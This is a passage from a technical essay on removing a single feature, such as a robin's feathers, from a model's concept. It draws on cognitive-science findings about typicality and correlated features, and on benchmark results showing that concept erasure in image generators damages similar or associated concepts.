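An editor can also leave every weight as it is and remove something from the signal on its way through the model. The simplest way is *projection*. If *x* is the signal and *u* is a direction of length 1 that represents feathers, the edited signal is:

*x* − (*x* · *u*)*u*

Projecting a signal *x* away from a direction *u* subtracts the part of *x* that lies along *u*. For example, if *x* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). SAFREE, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared, projects the words of a prompt away from the directions associated with an unwanted concept. *FlowErase-OPD* describes another method, DVE, which looks for directions that represent concepts in the velocities of flow-matching models.

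Unlike an edit to the weights, projection removes as much of the feature from a concept as that concept's own signal contains, however similar the concept is to the robin. If *u* represented feathers perfectly, projection would leave the concept of a teapot unchanged but remove feathers completely from the concept of a sparrow. Projection therefore removes the feature from every concept if it is applied everywhere.

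A more elaborate approach uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal signal from many components, with only a few active at a time. Researchers call these components features, although they may not match anything people would list as a feature of a robin. Ideally, one component would respond only to feathers, and an editor could set it to zero and pass the rebuilt signal on. SAeUron, another method in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, erases whole concepts by switching off components in this way.

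To affect only robins, either kind of edit would need a condition that turns it on only when the model is processing a robin. In a language model, this condition could be the position of the word "robin". In an image generator drawing a robin next to a sparrow, the method would have to identify at each step which part of the unfinished image was the robin. The edit would also need a direction or component for feathers that did not include wings or birds in general.

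These methods are easy to undo, which helps an editor who makes a mistake. That is a weakness if the aim is to keep users from seeing something, because anyone with the model's code and weights can remove the extra step. These methods also don't necessarily disturb neighbouring concepts less than other methods do. Wang and colleagues point out that the disturbance depends on how widely the intervention changes the model's internal signals.

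### Why "remove" is harder to specify than "replace"

An editor who wants a model to say that robins have blue breasts can edit it until it answers "blue". Removing feathers from the model's concept of a robin rules out one answer but doesn't specify a replacement. A language model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 1, so making "feathers" less likely after "a robin's body is covered in" makes other words more likely. Unless the editor chooses a replacement, the model may answer "fur".

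Erasure methods differ in what they substitute for the erased concept. ESD steers the model away from the concept without specifying a replacement, and *All but One* (2023) reports that it tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated. Other methods substitute an empty prompt, which would remove the whole robin. Many use a broader concept, as when Li and colleagues replace Snoopy with a dog, but the obvious broader concept for a robin is a bird, which also has feathers.

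Asking an image model for "a robin without feathers" may not work. Wang and colleagues note that the text encoders of image models often treat a prompt as an unordered collection of words, so the word "feathers" could add feathers even after "without". Subtracting a feather direction avoids this problem, but the editor has to decide how much to subtract, because too little leaves some feathers and too much can distort the rest of the bird.

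Even a successful edit may leave the old knowledge in place. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) describes editors like ROME as adding a new association on top of the original one rather than replacing it. When the goal is to add a new fact, making the new answer more likely than the old one may be enough. Someone who wants to remove a feature, such as a bird's feathers, would also have to check prompts that might bring the old association back.

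The practical solution is probably to replace the feature rather than just remove it, for example by specifying that robins have bare skin. This gives any of these methods a definite goal, but the editor still has to decide what else should follow, such as whether a bare-skinned robin still flies, because none of the objectives above includes a rule for this.

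## What do the human findings predict for edits to a model?

The human findings suggest what else will probably change when an editor removes "has feathers" from a model's concept of a robin. But they come from people, including patients, and from small simulated networks, so they are useful to an editor only if large models organise their concepts in a similar way. Nearly all the evidence on whether they do concerns language models. The studies compare people's judgements with models' answers or internal signals, and none of them involves permanently removing a feature.

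### Do models treat some birds as more typical than others?

Typicality may also arise in neural networks. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses a simplified network that learns the properties of many objects. Once the network has learned a distinction between categories, each object has a position along an internal axis for that distinction, and this position can measure how typical the object is. This position depends on the statistics of the training data. A network that learns about animals might therefore represent robins as more typical birds than ostriches simply because robins share more properties with other birds.

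Measurements in real language models have given conflicting results on whether this happens. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with three classic sets of human ratings, two of them by Rosch, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. An algorithm clustered each model's internal signals for the items. In each model's best layer, the clusters matched the human categories at about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study measured typicality as the cosine between the signal for an item, such as "robin", and the signal for its category's name, such as "bird". For most models, the rank correlation between these cosines and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

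Other measures show a closer match between models and people. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023), the probabilities that models gave to items as members of a category correlated with Rosch's typicality ranks in nearly all categories. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64 in an earlier comparison, against only 0.24 to 0.41 for the older models in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021). The 2025 paper's own study asked people and models to name kinds of everyday things, such as kinds of dog, and found little agreement at this narrower level.

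How researchers obtain the internal signal also matters. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 70B, which Shani and colleagues also tested. They showed the model descriptions paired with the right words, then gave it the description of another thing rather than a bare word. They assigned each thing to the category whose prototype was closest to its signal, and 91 percent of these assignments matched people's. Comparing the signals with those of individual category members worked about as well, so the result favours neither prototype theory nor exemplar theory.

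Shani and colleagues' measure may still be more relevant to model editing, because an edit changes internal signals rather than ratings. They also found that the layers that best separated categories matched typicality less closely than the model's input layer did. An edit in one of those layers might spread to other birds largely regardless of how typical they are. The match was closer in several encoders, which are models built to represent text rather than continue it, including two text encoders from CLIP, a family that many image models use to process prompts.

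### Do correlated features affect one another?

Language models have learned a good deal about which features go with which concepts. In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) had the model list the features of 1,854 objects. Its lists predicted how similar the objects were and which categories they belonged to about as well as lists written by people.

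Models can also distinguish common features from distinctive ones. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models how likely a duck is to lay eggs (category validity) and how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck (cue validity). When they averaged the ratings within three groups of models, the averages correlated with people's ratings at 0.79 to 0.87 for category validity and 0.73 to 0.75 for cue validity.

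In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) examined models' internal representations, whereas the studies above rely on models' answers. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly. For each of 32 scales, they found a direction inside the model by averaging the differences between its vectors for the two words in ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". The more closely two directions lined up, the more strongly people's ratings on those two scales were correlated.

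The researchers then pushed the model's signal for a word along one scale's direction and asked the model about a different scale. For example, they could push "piano" towards "beautiful" and check whether the model became more likely to call a piano soft. The side effect was larger for pairs of scales whose directions had a higher cosine similarity. Side effects were much smaller in a model with 70 billion parameters than in one with 3 billion, but so were the intended effects.

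This is good evidence that changing one feature of a concept in a model also changes the features correlated with it. It does not show that the change reaches neighbouring concepts, because the side effects were on the same word. Making "piano" more beautiful, for example, might leave "violin" unchanged. The scales also measure general impressions, and three dimensions, roughly whether a thing is good, strong or active, account for more than half of the variation in people's ratings. Specific features such as feathers and wings may be linked in a different way.

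An editor could try to prevent side effects by removing the overlap between feature directions. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) tested whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between the main directions in which words vary. Whitening lowered the correlation between the models' signals and people's ratings by about 20 percent on average. The overlap between features therefore seems to be part of the model's information about words, which counts against the idea that models store features independently.

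### Do models extend properties to similar things?

Predicting which neighbours an edit will damage requires a measure of how similar concepts are, and models' similarity judgements mostly match people's. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues of 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. The researchers used these judgements to place 1,854 objects in a 66-dimensional space, once for people and once for each of two models. The models' spaces closely resembled the human one.

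Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Models trained to follow instructions agreed with people more than models without this training. Agreement was higher for typical members of categories, and lower for animals and food than for furniture and containers. Human similarity ratings may therefore predict the effects of editing a model's concept of a chair better than those of editing its concept of a robin.

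Being larger or newer helps a model match people, but not reliably. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), four newer models matched human ratings better than GPT-3.5 did, but model size explained only 16 percent of the variation in agreement. Studdiford and colleagues found that some open models matched people better than GPT-5.4, which scored much higher on standard tests of ability.

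The similarity measured between concepts can also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared similarities from feature lists, choices among three items and ratings of pairs. People's concepts had much the same structure in each task, but the models' structure varied. The models' ratings of pairs accounted for less than half the variance in the human structure. A model's rating of how similar robins and sparrows are may therefore be a poor guide to how an edit will spread.

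Models differ most from people on sensory features, like the ones at issue here. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's internal signals to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The predictions were right 52 percent of the time, against a ceiling of 68 percent set by how consistent people's choices were. They were worst when people had relied on colour or texture. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 concepts, and both models matched people less well on sensory and motor features. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images. But in Studdiford and colleagues' comparison, models trained on images as well as text agreed with people no more than other models did, and slightly less after allowing for other differences between models. None of these studies tested a model that generates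 images, which might contain much more information about what feathers look like.

People also use similarity to judge whether a property of one animal applies to another. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether models do the same with invented properties. They told four models that a category such as birds was "daxable" and asked whether another thing was daxable too. Between 79 and 90 percent of the answers followed category membership, with a yes for robins and a no for chairs. But the models were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were more similar. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was measured from people's odd-one-out choices, and 0.26 to 0.42 when it was measured from text.

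Rodriguez and colleagues then located the part of each model's internal signal that carried its judgement of whether one thing is a kind of another. When they copied this part from one question into another, the model gave the expected answer 80 to 85 percent of the time. The rate fell to between 63 and 67 percent in harder cases, where members were unlike their category and outsiders resembled it, as bees resemble birds. With the text-based measure of similarity, it fell by only 3 to 5 points. The models' knowledge of what counts as a bird therefore seems to overlap with their knowledge of what resembles one. However, these tests concern inferences from birds to robins, while the robin edit raises the question of whether a change to robins also affects sparrows.

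### A robin, a sparrow and an ostrich

Similarity alone is enough to predict how an edit to a single linear layer will spread. Suppose that one output of the layer represents feathers and is 1 for the robin, the sparrow and the ostrich, and that an editor wants to lower it to 0 for the robin. All three keys have a length of 1. The cosine is 0.9 between the robin's and sparrow's keys, 0.5 between the robin's and ostrich's, and 0.3 between the sparrow's and ostrich's. (These numbers are invented for the example.)

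The smallest edit changes each neighbour in proportion to its cosine with the robin, so the sparrow loses 0.9 and the ostrich loses 0.5.

To leave the sparrow exactly as it was, the edit can use only the part of the robin's key that does not overlap with the sparrow's, which is *k*ᵣ − 0.9*k*ₛ. Multiplying this remainder by the sparrow's key gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and multiplying it by the robin's key gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The smallest change to the weights that protects the sparrow is therefore:

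Δ = −(*k*ᵣ − 0.9*k*ₛ)ᵀ / 0.19

The remainder has length √0.19, so the weight change has size √0.19 / 0.19 = 2.29, compared with 1 for the unprotected edit. The dot product of the remainder and the ostrich's key is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.23, so the ostrich's output changes by −0.23 / 0.19 = −1.21.

| Edit | Robin's feathers | Sparrow's feathers | Ostrich's feathers | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
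| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest edit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Smallest edit that protects the sparrow | 0 | 1 | −0.21 | 2.29 |
| Smallest edit that protects both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.75 |

Protecting the sparrow moves the damage to the ostrich, which ends up with a lower value for feathers than the robin. Protecting the ostrich as well solves the problem for these three birds, but the weights have to change even more, which could do greater damage to an unprotected fourth bird.

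An editor could easily make this mistake. Li and colleagues' rule protects only the concepts that would change more than average (here, by more than 0.7), so it would cover the sparrow but not the ostrich.

Protecting one neighbour can also protect others that are similar enough to it. If the cosine between the sparrow's and ostrich's keys were 0.45, protecting the sparrow would make no difference to the ostrich, which would still lose 0.5. If the cosine were about 0.56, the ostrich would lose nothing. The concepts most at risk are those that resemble the robin in ways that the sparrow does not.

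### Seven predictions

The human findings lead to seven predictions about removing one feature from one concept in a model. Two simpler accounts lead to different predictions. If a model stored every feature of every concept independently, an editor could remove feathers from its concept of a robin without changing anything else. If only overall similarity mattered, the damage to another concept would depend on how similar it is to the edited one, as in the calculation above, and not on which feature the editor removes.

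| Prediction from the human findings | If features are independent | If only overall similarity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Damage falls with distance from the edited concept | No damage at any distance | Damage falls with distance |
| Correlated features go together | Other features stay as they were | Correlated features change no more than others |
| Widely shared features spread more damage than distinctive ones | No damage from either | Equal damage from both |
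| Features that others depend on are harder to cut cleanly | All features are equally easy to cut | Dependence makes no difference |
| Dense categories, such as animals, suffer more than sparse ones | No difference | They suffer more, but only because neighbours are closer |
| Edits to typical members spread further than edits to atypical ones | No difference | They spread further, but only because typical members have more close neighbours |
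| A cut feature returns when its usual companions are present | It does not return | It can return with any prompt that differs enough from the edited one |

Studies that erase a whole concept can test the predictions about distance, dense categories and typical members. Testing the other predictions requires editing a particular feature.

**Damage should fall with distance.** People extend a new property more readily to similar animals, and the models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested did much the same when reasoning from a category to other things. If the robin edit changes the sparrow concept more than the ostrich concept, that would be evidence against independent features, but it would not show that anything beyond overall similarity matters. Evidence from brain damage complicates the prediction because it suggests that atypical animals are the most likely to gain features they should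 not have. An edit that also blurred bird concepts in general might therefore remove feathers from the sparrow concept and add flight to the ostrich concept. A test that adds up all changes could miss the difference between lost and gained features.

Removing one feature from a concept should weaken the features correlated with it most. McRae and colleagues found that correlated features helped people to understand the names of living things quickly, and Kozlowski and Boutyline found side effects between correlated scales inside models. Removing feathers from a model's concept of a robin should therefore weaken its wings and beak more than its habit of eating worms. The beak is a better test than flight, because a model may sensibly infer that a featherless robin cannot fly, but missing feathers do not imply a missing beak.

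**Removing a widely shared feature should cause more collateral change.** People with semantic dementia keep widely shared features longest. Removing feathers from the robin would mean overcoming connections that support feathers in nearly every bird, so it should interfere with other birds more than removing the red breast would. This comparison could be unfair, however, because a sparrow has no red breast to lose. An editor should either count any change to the sparrow's breast or compare two features that both birds have, one common among birds and one rare. The logarithmic family resemblance score predicts the opposite pattern for relational change, because one fewer feathered bird hardly affects the typicality of the rest.

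**Features that others depend on should be harder to remove without changing those others.** People find it harder to imagine a concept without a feature that many of its other features depend on, such as a robin's wings. In a model, removing wings would similarly change more of the robin's other features or require a larger edit. This prediction has less support than those about distance and correlation, because none of the comparisons with models measured which features depend on which. Even in people, the clinicians' concepts of depression matched how common symptoms were much more closely than how causally important they were. A model that has mainly learned which features occur together might do the same.

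Animals have more correlated features and more close neighbours than artifacts do, so editing an animal concept such as robin should change neighbouring concepts more than editing an artifact concept such as chair. Overall similarity predicts the same difference. A useful test would therefore compare neighbours that are equally close to the edited concepts, such as a bird whose key has a cosine of 0.7 with robin's and a piece of furniture whose key has a cosine of 0.7 with chair's. If the bird still changed more, correlated features would be a plausible explanation. Studdiford and colleagues found that models agree with people least about animals and food, so an editor should measure how densely packed the concepts are in the model rather than assume that it matches human data.

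**Edits to typical members should spread further.** People extend new properties more readily from typical animals than from atypical ones. Similarity alone can produce part of this pattern. In the example with three birds, the smallest edit to the robin changes the other two by a total of 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the same edit to the sparrow and 0.8 for the ostrich. Within any single pair, though, the effect is the same in both directions. For example, if the editor changes either the robin or the ostrich, the other loses 0.5. If editing the robin harmed the ostrich more than the reverse, and their keys had the same length, similarity alone could not explain the difference. Shani and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt this prediction, since a model whose internal signals barely reflect typicality may have no such asymmetry.

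**A cut feature returns with its usual companions.** If correlated features restore one another in a large model, as they do in the small networks, the prompt "a robin spreading its wings" might bring the feathers back after an apparently successful edit. But any added words can change the robin's key and so weaken the edit. If the new key had the same length as the edited one and a cosine of 0.8 with it, only 80 percent of the cut would apply, and a fifth of the feathers would return even with the prompt "a robin on a red car". To separate the two explanations, an editor would need to compare prompts that mention wings or a beak with prompts that don't but change the key by the same amount.

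## Does erasing one concept from an image model damage similar concepts?

Erasing a concept from an image model usually damages similar concepts, and tends to damage the closest ones most. This supports the first of the seven predictions, that damage falls with distance from the erased concept. The evidence is about erasing whole concepts, such as all cats, and most of it comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, open image models from 2022. Damage varies widely between methods, and can be small if the person editing the model names the neighbouring concepts to protect.

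### Cats and tigers

Amara and colleagues built a benchmark called EraseBench, with more than 100 concepts and prompts for each. They found each target's neighbours by asking a language model for related concepts and consulting the category hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People then checked the lists and removed concepts that image models drew badly. For "cat", the similar-looking neighbours are the tiger, cheetah, lynx and panther.

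The five methods tested on Stable Diffusion were ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. MACE calculates new weights directly, as UCE does, but first trains a small add-on module for each concept to be erased. Receler inserts small trained layers after the cross-attention layers. Both Receler and AdvUnlearn train against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

After each erasure, the researchers generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then classified the images. The table gives the percentage it classified correctly, averaged over ten targets and their similar-looking neighbours. An ideal method would lower the first two numbers to near zero and leave the third at 85.0.

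| Method | Erased concept | Its synonyms and subtypes | Similar-looking neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |

Four methods each lowered the neighbouring concepts' scores by about 20 points. UCE lowered them by only 2.3 points, but it also erased the target concept the least. But weaker erasure does not always cause less damage. ESD left the target recognisable three times as often as Receler did, and both methods damaged the neighbours equally.

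CLIP's classifications also understate the damage from UCE, since a tiger with badly placed legs still counts as a tiger. Amara and colleagues therefore used a second model, trained on people's ratings, to score images for visible distortions, with higher scores for cleaner images. Erasing "cat" with UCE lowered the score from 87.7 to 72.4, slightly below the scores for MACE (73.5) and AdvUnlearn (74.6). Eleven people also compared pairs of images and tended to prefer those from the unedited model to those made after UCE.

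Erasure did much less damage to distant concepts. When the researchers erased cats, goats or seals, CLIP still recognised every hot-air balloon and house, whichever method they had used. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, found the same pattern with a harder set of unrelated concepts. They erased ten concepts one after another, including apples, Pikachu and Van Gogh's style, and had a vision-language model judge the images. After the first erasure, 12 of 13 methods did worse on related concepts than on unrelated ones. With MACE, for example, accuracy was 69 percent on related concepts and 83 percent on unrelated ones. The exception was UCE, with 65 percent on related concepts and 39 percent on unrelated ones. After ten erasures, several methods no longer showed a difference because accuracy was very low on both kinds of concept.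 One version of ESD scored 9 percent on related concepts and 8 percent on unrelated ones.

EraseBench's lists contain a few mistakes that make the damage look worse than it is. The panda is listed as a neighbour of the bear and the ibex as a neighbour of the goat, but pandas are bears and ibexes are wild goats, so both should disappear with the target. These are only 2 of the 40 similar-looking neighbours, so even losing both completely would lower the average by no more than 5 points. These mistakes cannot explain a drop of 20 points, but they could explain UCE's drop of 2.3. Another part of the benchmark contains the same mistake with sundaes and ice cream.

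All ten targets in the similar-looking set are animals, so these averages cannot be used to test the prediction that animals are damaged more than artifacts. One case elsewhere in the benchmark suggests that artifacts can be damaged too. Erasing the ukulele lowered accuracy on acoustic guitars from 96 percent to between 21 and 78 percent, a bigger drop than erasing cats caused for tigers with any of the five methods. But this may be because a guitar is more similar to a ukulele than a tiger is to a cat.

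### Locks and keys

Neighbours such as cats and tigers share many features, but their names may also appear together in the model's training data. EraseBench includes pairs that people associate with each other, some of which, such as locks and keys, share few visible features. If the damage depended only on shared features, erasing locks should do little harm to keys.

| Erased concept | Neighbour | No edit | UCE | MACE | ESD | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
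|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Tiger | 100 | 90 | 86 | 94 | 27 | 99 |
| Cat | Lynx | 94 | 69 | 69 | 75 | 12 | 74 |
| Lock | Key | 98 | 83 | 50 | 59 | 30 | 72 |
| Sun | Moon | 73 | 70 | 51 | 62 | 36 | 56 |
| Cup | Saucer | 87 | 80 | 74 | 79 | 80 | 68 |

Erasing locks lowered the score for keys more than erasing cats lowered the score for tigers, with every method except Receler. The score for saucers fell by 7 to 19 points. The moon is a weaker test, because the sun and moon both look like bright discs in the sky.

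Across all the associated pairs, average accuracy on the concept that was not erased fell from 88.5 percent to between 57.5 and 86.1 percent, depending on the erasure method. This drop was at least as large as the one for similar-looking neighbours with Receler and AdvUnlearn, and about the same with the other three methods. But the average is hard to interpret because some of the associated pairs, such as cat and dog or pen and pencil, also look alike.

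The results for keys suggest that erasing a concept can damage an associated concept that doesn't much resemble it. The text encoder may have learned overlapping embeddings for "lock" and "key" from captions that mention the two together. An edit to "lock" would then partly apply to "key", however different the objects look. People's lists of features would not reveal this risk, so an editor who wanted to protect the concepts neighbouring "robin" might also have to check associated ones, such as nests and worms. Kim and colleagues study co-occurring concepts because of a similar concern.

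### Spaniels and shepherds

Dog breeds are a harder test than cats and tigers because breeds share nearly all their features. In *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) erased three breeds of dog, three flowers and three birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. For each target, they measured accuracy on the five most similar breeds or species. They used a classifier they had trained to tell such close relatives apart, with 1,000 generated images of each.

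They also introduced FADE, which trains a small add-on to the model. Its loss has one term that pushes the model's output for the target away from the original, one that pulls it towards a neutral output, and one that penalises any change in the model's predictions for the five neighbours. Concept Ablation trains the model to treat the target as a broader concept, such as a dog, and SPM adds small adapters that should act only on the target. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the nine targets, in percent.

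| Method | Success at erasing the target | Accuracy on the five neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Receler | 100 | 0.1 to 6 |
| ESD | 100 | 4 to 48 |
| UCE | 98 to 100 | 32 to 61 |
| Concept Ablation | 27 to 79 | 54 to 84 |
| SPM | 34 to 99 | 62 to 95 |
| FADE | 99.6 to 100 | 90 to 97 |

UCE hardly affected recognition of the similar-looking animals in EraseBench, but here it lost about half of the neighbours. This may be partly because Thakral and colleagues told it to preserve only the general word, such as "dog". The dog and flower lists contain no subtypes of the targets, so none of the losses there count as successful erasure.

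Thakral and colleagues also compared accuracy on each neighbouring concept with how similar its pictures were to the target's. ESD started to fail at a similarity of 78 percent and Receler at 80 percent, but SPM did not until about 90 percent. Damage therefore falls as similarity to the target falls, even among close neighbours, but it becomes severe at a different level of similarity for each method.

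In the examples Thakral and colleagues looked at, Concept Ablation and SPM often left neighbouring breeds with their general shape but without details such as their colouring. The drawings by people with semantic dementia contain similar errors. Thakral and colleagues did not count which features the model lost.

Other neighbours disappeared altogether. After the blanket flower was erased, the prompt "Black-eyed Susan flower" produced a girl with a black eye, and "Sweet William flower" produced a man. The model had stopped connecting these names with the flowers, rather than drawing the flowers with a feature missing. Thakral and colleagues saw this mainly with ESD and Receler.

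In FADE's own evaluation, the method scored lower with human judges than with the classifier. Forty participants looked at examples of each breed or species and then judged the generated images. They gave FADE 69.6 percent for keeping the neighbours and 51.9 percent for erasing the target. Many people cannot tell a Welsh springer spaniel from an English one, so the difficulty of the task may explain some of the gap.

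Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, repeated part of this test on a newer kind of model, a *distilled* model, which learns from a slower one to produce an image in a few steps rather than 50 or more. Theirs was also based on Stable Diffusion. They erased the German shepherd with FADE and with their own method, CePU, which uses the consistency of the model's predictions from one step to the next as its training signal.

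CePU and FADE both removed the German shepherd almost completely. Average accuracy on five similar breeds was 79.04 percent before the edit, 77.76 percent after CePU and 75.28 percent after FADE. Almost all of the difference between the methods comes from the Malinois, a Belgian shepherd dog that looks much like a German shepherd. Accuracy on the Malinois fell from 35.2 to 22.4 percent with FADE but only to 35.0 percent with CePU. The two methods were within half a point of each other on each of the other four breeds. An average over several neighbours can therefore hide serious damage to the closest one.

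### Choosing which neighbours to protect

CePU and FADE did so well on these breeds partly because the training included them as concepts to preserve. An editor who wants to do the same for the robin has to decide which birds or other concepts to preserve. The editor could ask a language model for similar concepts or compare the embeddings of their names. For FADE, Thakral and colleagues instead used the image model to generate pictures of every candidate, averaged CLIP's representations of each candidate's images, and chose the five candidates closest to the target.

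George and colleagues measured closeness by how the model removes noise. They gave the model the same noisy pictures with two different prompts and compared its predictions:

distance(robin, sparrow) = average of ‖ old(*x*, robin) − old(*x*, sparrow) ‖²

As before, *x* is an unfinished picture and old(*x*, robin) is the noise the model predicts for it before the edit. The distance is small if the model would remove almost the same noise for both prompts. The method uses this distance to replace each prompt for the erased concept with the closest suitable alternative, such as "peach on board" for "apple on board", and to choose the ten closest related concepts to protect. It protects them by *replay*, which means continuing to train the model to treat them as it did before. It recalculates the distances before each new erasure because earlier edits may have changed them.

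After one erasure, the method of choosing replacements and protected concepts made little difference. Accuracy on related concepts was 84 percent with the model's own predictions, 81 percent with text similarity and 86 percent with a language model's choices. After ten erasures, it was 74, 61 and 60 percent. These comparisons changed the replacements and the protected concepts together, so they do not show which mattered more. A separate test isolated replay and found that it helped related concepts much more than unrelated ones. After ten erasures, replay raised accuracy from 39 to 74 percent on related concepts and from 78 to 87 percent on unrelated ones.

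The choice of replacement also affects how much protection the neighbours need. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) erased ten concepts with five kinds of replacement and kept everything else the same. Replacements that overlapped with the target left too much of it behind. Unrelated replacements erased it well but did the most damage to neighbours and other concepts. The best compromise was a sibling, such as another breed of dog for a corgi. This fits the calculation for a single linear layer, in which moving the target further also moves the neighbour further.

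Zhang and colleagues then used one sibling as the replacement and put others on the list of concepts to protect. With SPEED, Li and colleagues' editing method, this lowered CLIP's accuracy on cats from 100 percent to 0, but on neighbouring concepts only from 99.8 to 99.6 percent. So erasing a concept thoroughly does not always make its neighbours unrecognisable, although CLIP accuracy could miss distortions like those EraseBench found with UCE. Wang and colleagues analyse mathematically whether overlap sets a lower limit on damage.

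A list of similar concepts can also be used to choose what else to erase. *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph that links words with similar embeddings. It follows links up to two steps from the target, scores the words it reaches by how closely they connect to the target, and erases the eight highest-scoring words along with the target. For "bear", these include "grizzly" and "panda", which is correct because both are bears. But similar embeddings do not show whether a word names a subtype of the target or a sibling, so the same procedure might remove sparrows if the target were "robin".

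### Neighbours that nobody listed

No editor can list every concept that an edit might affect, so it matters whether protecting a few neighbours also helps the rest. Thakral and colleagues tested FADE on the 100 concepts closest to each target, although the method had protected only the closest five. Accuracy stayed above 75 percent throughout. This is encouraging, but the other 95 were less similar to the target and so less at risk. To show that the protection had spread to them, the researchers would have needed to compare their accuracy with that after an equally thorough erasure that protected nothing.

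Patel and colleagues' results for celebrities are less encouraging. When they erased Angelina Jolie, they protected only general prompts such as "a woman", not other celebrities. Accuracy on four other film stars fell from 68 percent to 55 percent with CePU and to 23 percent with FADE. The same two methods lowered accuracy on the listed dog breeds by less than 4 points on average. The comparison is rough because faces and dogs differ in many ways, but it suggests that protecting a broad category, such as "bird", does not reliably protect its members, such as "sparrow".

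Protecting unrelated concepts helps even less. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" while protecting houses, elephants and boats, neighbouring concepts were still distorted. Protecting tigers and panthers improved the neighbours, but didn't restore their original quality. Protecting more of these neighbours also brought back more of the erased "cat" concept.

Erasing a concept's synonyms and subtypes along with it can sometimes reduce the harm to other concepts. When Amara and colleagues did this, the average score for freedom from distortions was 78.3, compared with 71.9 when they erased the concept alone. Adding unrelated concepts gave no such benefit (71.4). Defining the target more clearly may therefore help protect its neighbours. For the robin, this would mean applying the edit to "robin redbreast" and "European robin" as well as "robin".

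### From erased birds to missing feathers

Erasing the robin and removing its feathers both change how the model responds to the word "robin". In a single linear layer, the same proportion of either edit would carry over to the sparrow, so the neighbours damaged by erasing the robin should be the first to check after removing its feathers. This is less certain for methods such as ESD, which change many layers at once.

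Removing one feature might do less total damage than erasing a whole concept. A bald robin is much closer to an ordinary robin than an empty prompt or an unrelated object is, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that smaller changes do less harm. But removing a feature concentrates the effect on something the neighbouring concepts also have, which erasing the whole concept may leave alone.

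The scores from these studies don't show which effect is stronger, because they measure only whether a classifier recognises the neighbour. A classifier could fail to recognise a sparrow because the bird is bald, because it has the wrong markings or because the picture shows a tree instead. It might also recognise a bald sparrow if the beak and markings are right.

Gecko, another EraseBench measure, could be adapted to find missing features. A language model turns each prompt into questions, and a vision model answers them from the image. Amara and colleagues applied it to 6,246 prompt-image pairs from four erasures. On prompts for concepts that should have survived, the score fell from 77.6 percent to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE. Their questions covered what the prompts mentioned, such as whether a tiger was present. After a feather edit, an editor could instead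 ask whether each sparrow has feathers, wings and a beak.

George and colleagues' results also suggest that some features will be harder to isolate than others. Their method worked less well on artistic styles than on objects and people, which they attribute to the many visual features that styles share. Feathers are similarly common to all birds, so erasing the concept of a robin without damaging that of a sparrow may be easier than removing feathers from the robin concept alone.

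## Are attributes that usually occur together removed together in image models?

Erasing a concept from an image model can also remove things that often appear with it. After some methods erase Van Gogh's style, the model can no longer reliably draw stars. Other methods erase the style but leave the stars almost intact, so the loss is avoidable. These results only partly test the prediction that removing a robin's feathers would weaken its wings and beak more than its habit of eating worms, because stars are not part of Van Gogh's style the way feathers are part of a robin. No published study appears to have removed one typical feature from one object in an image model and then measured the effect on neighbouring concepts.

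### Blue couches and blue chairs

Saha and colleagues built a benchmark called SEE that combines objects with attributes. It has 79 everyday objects, from bicycles to toothbrushes, and three values each for size (small, medium, large), colour (red, green, blue) and material (wooden, rubber, metallic). Each prompt names an object and includes one value or none for each attribute, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, such as "a small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

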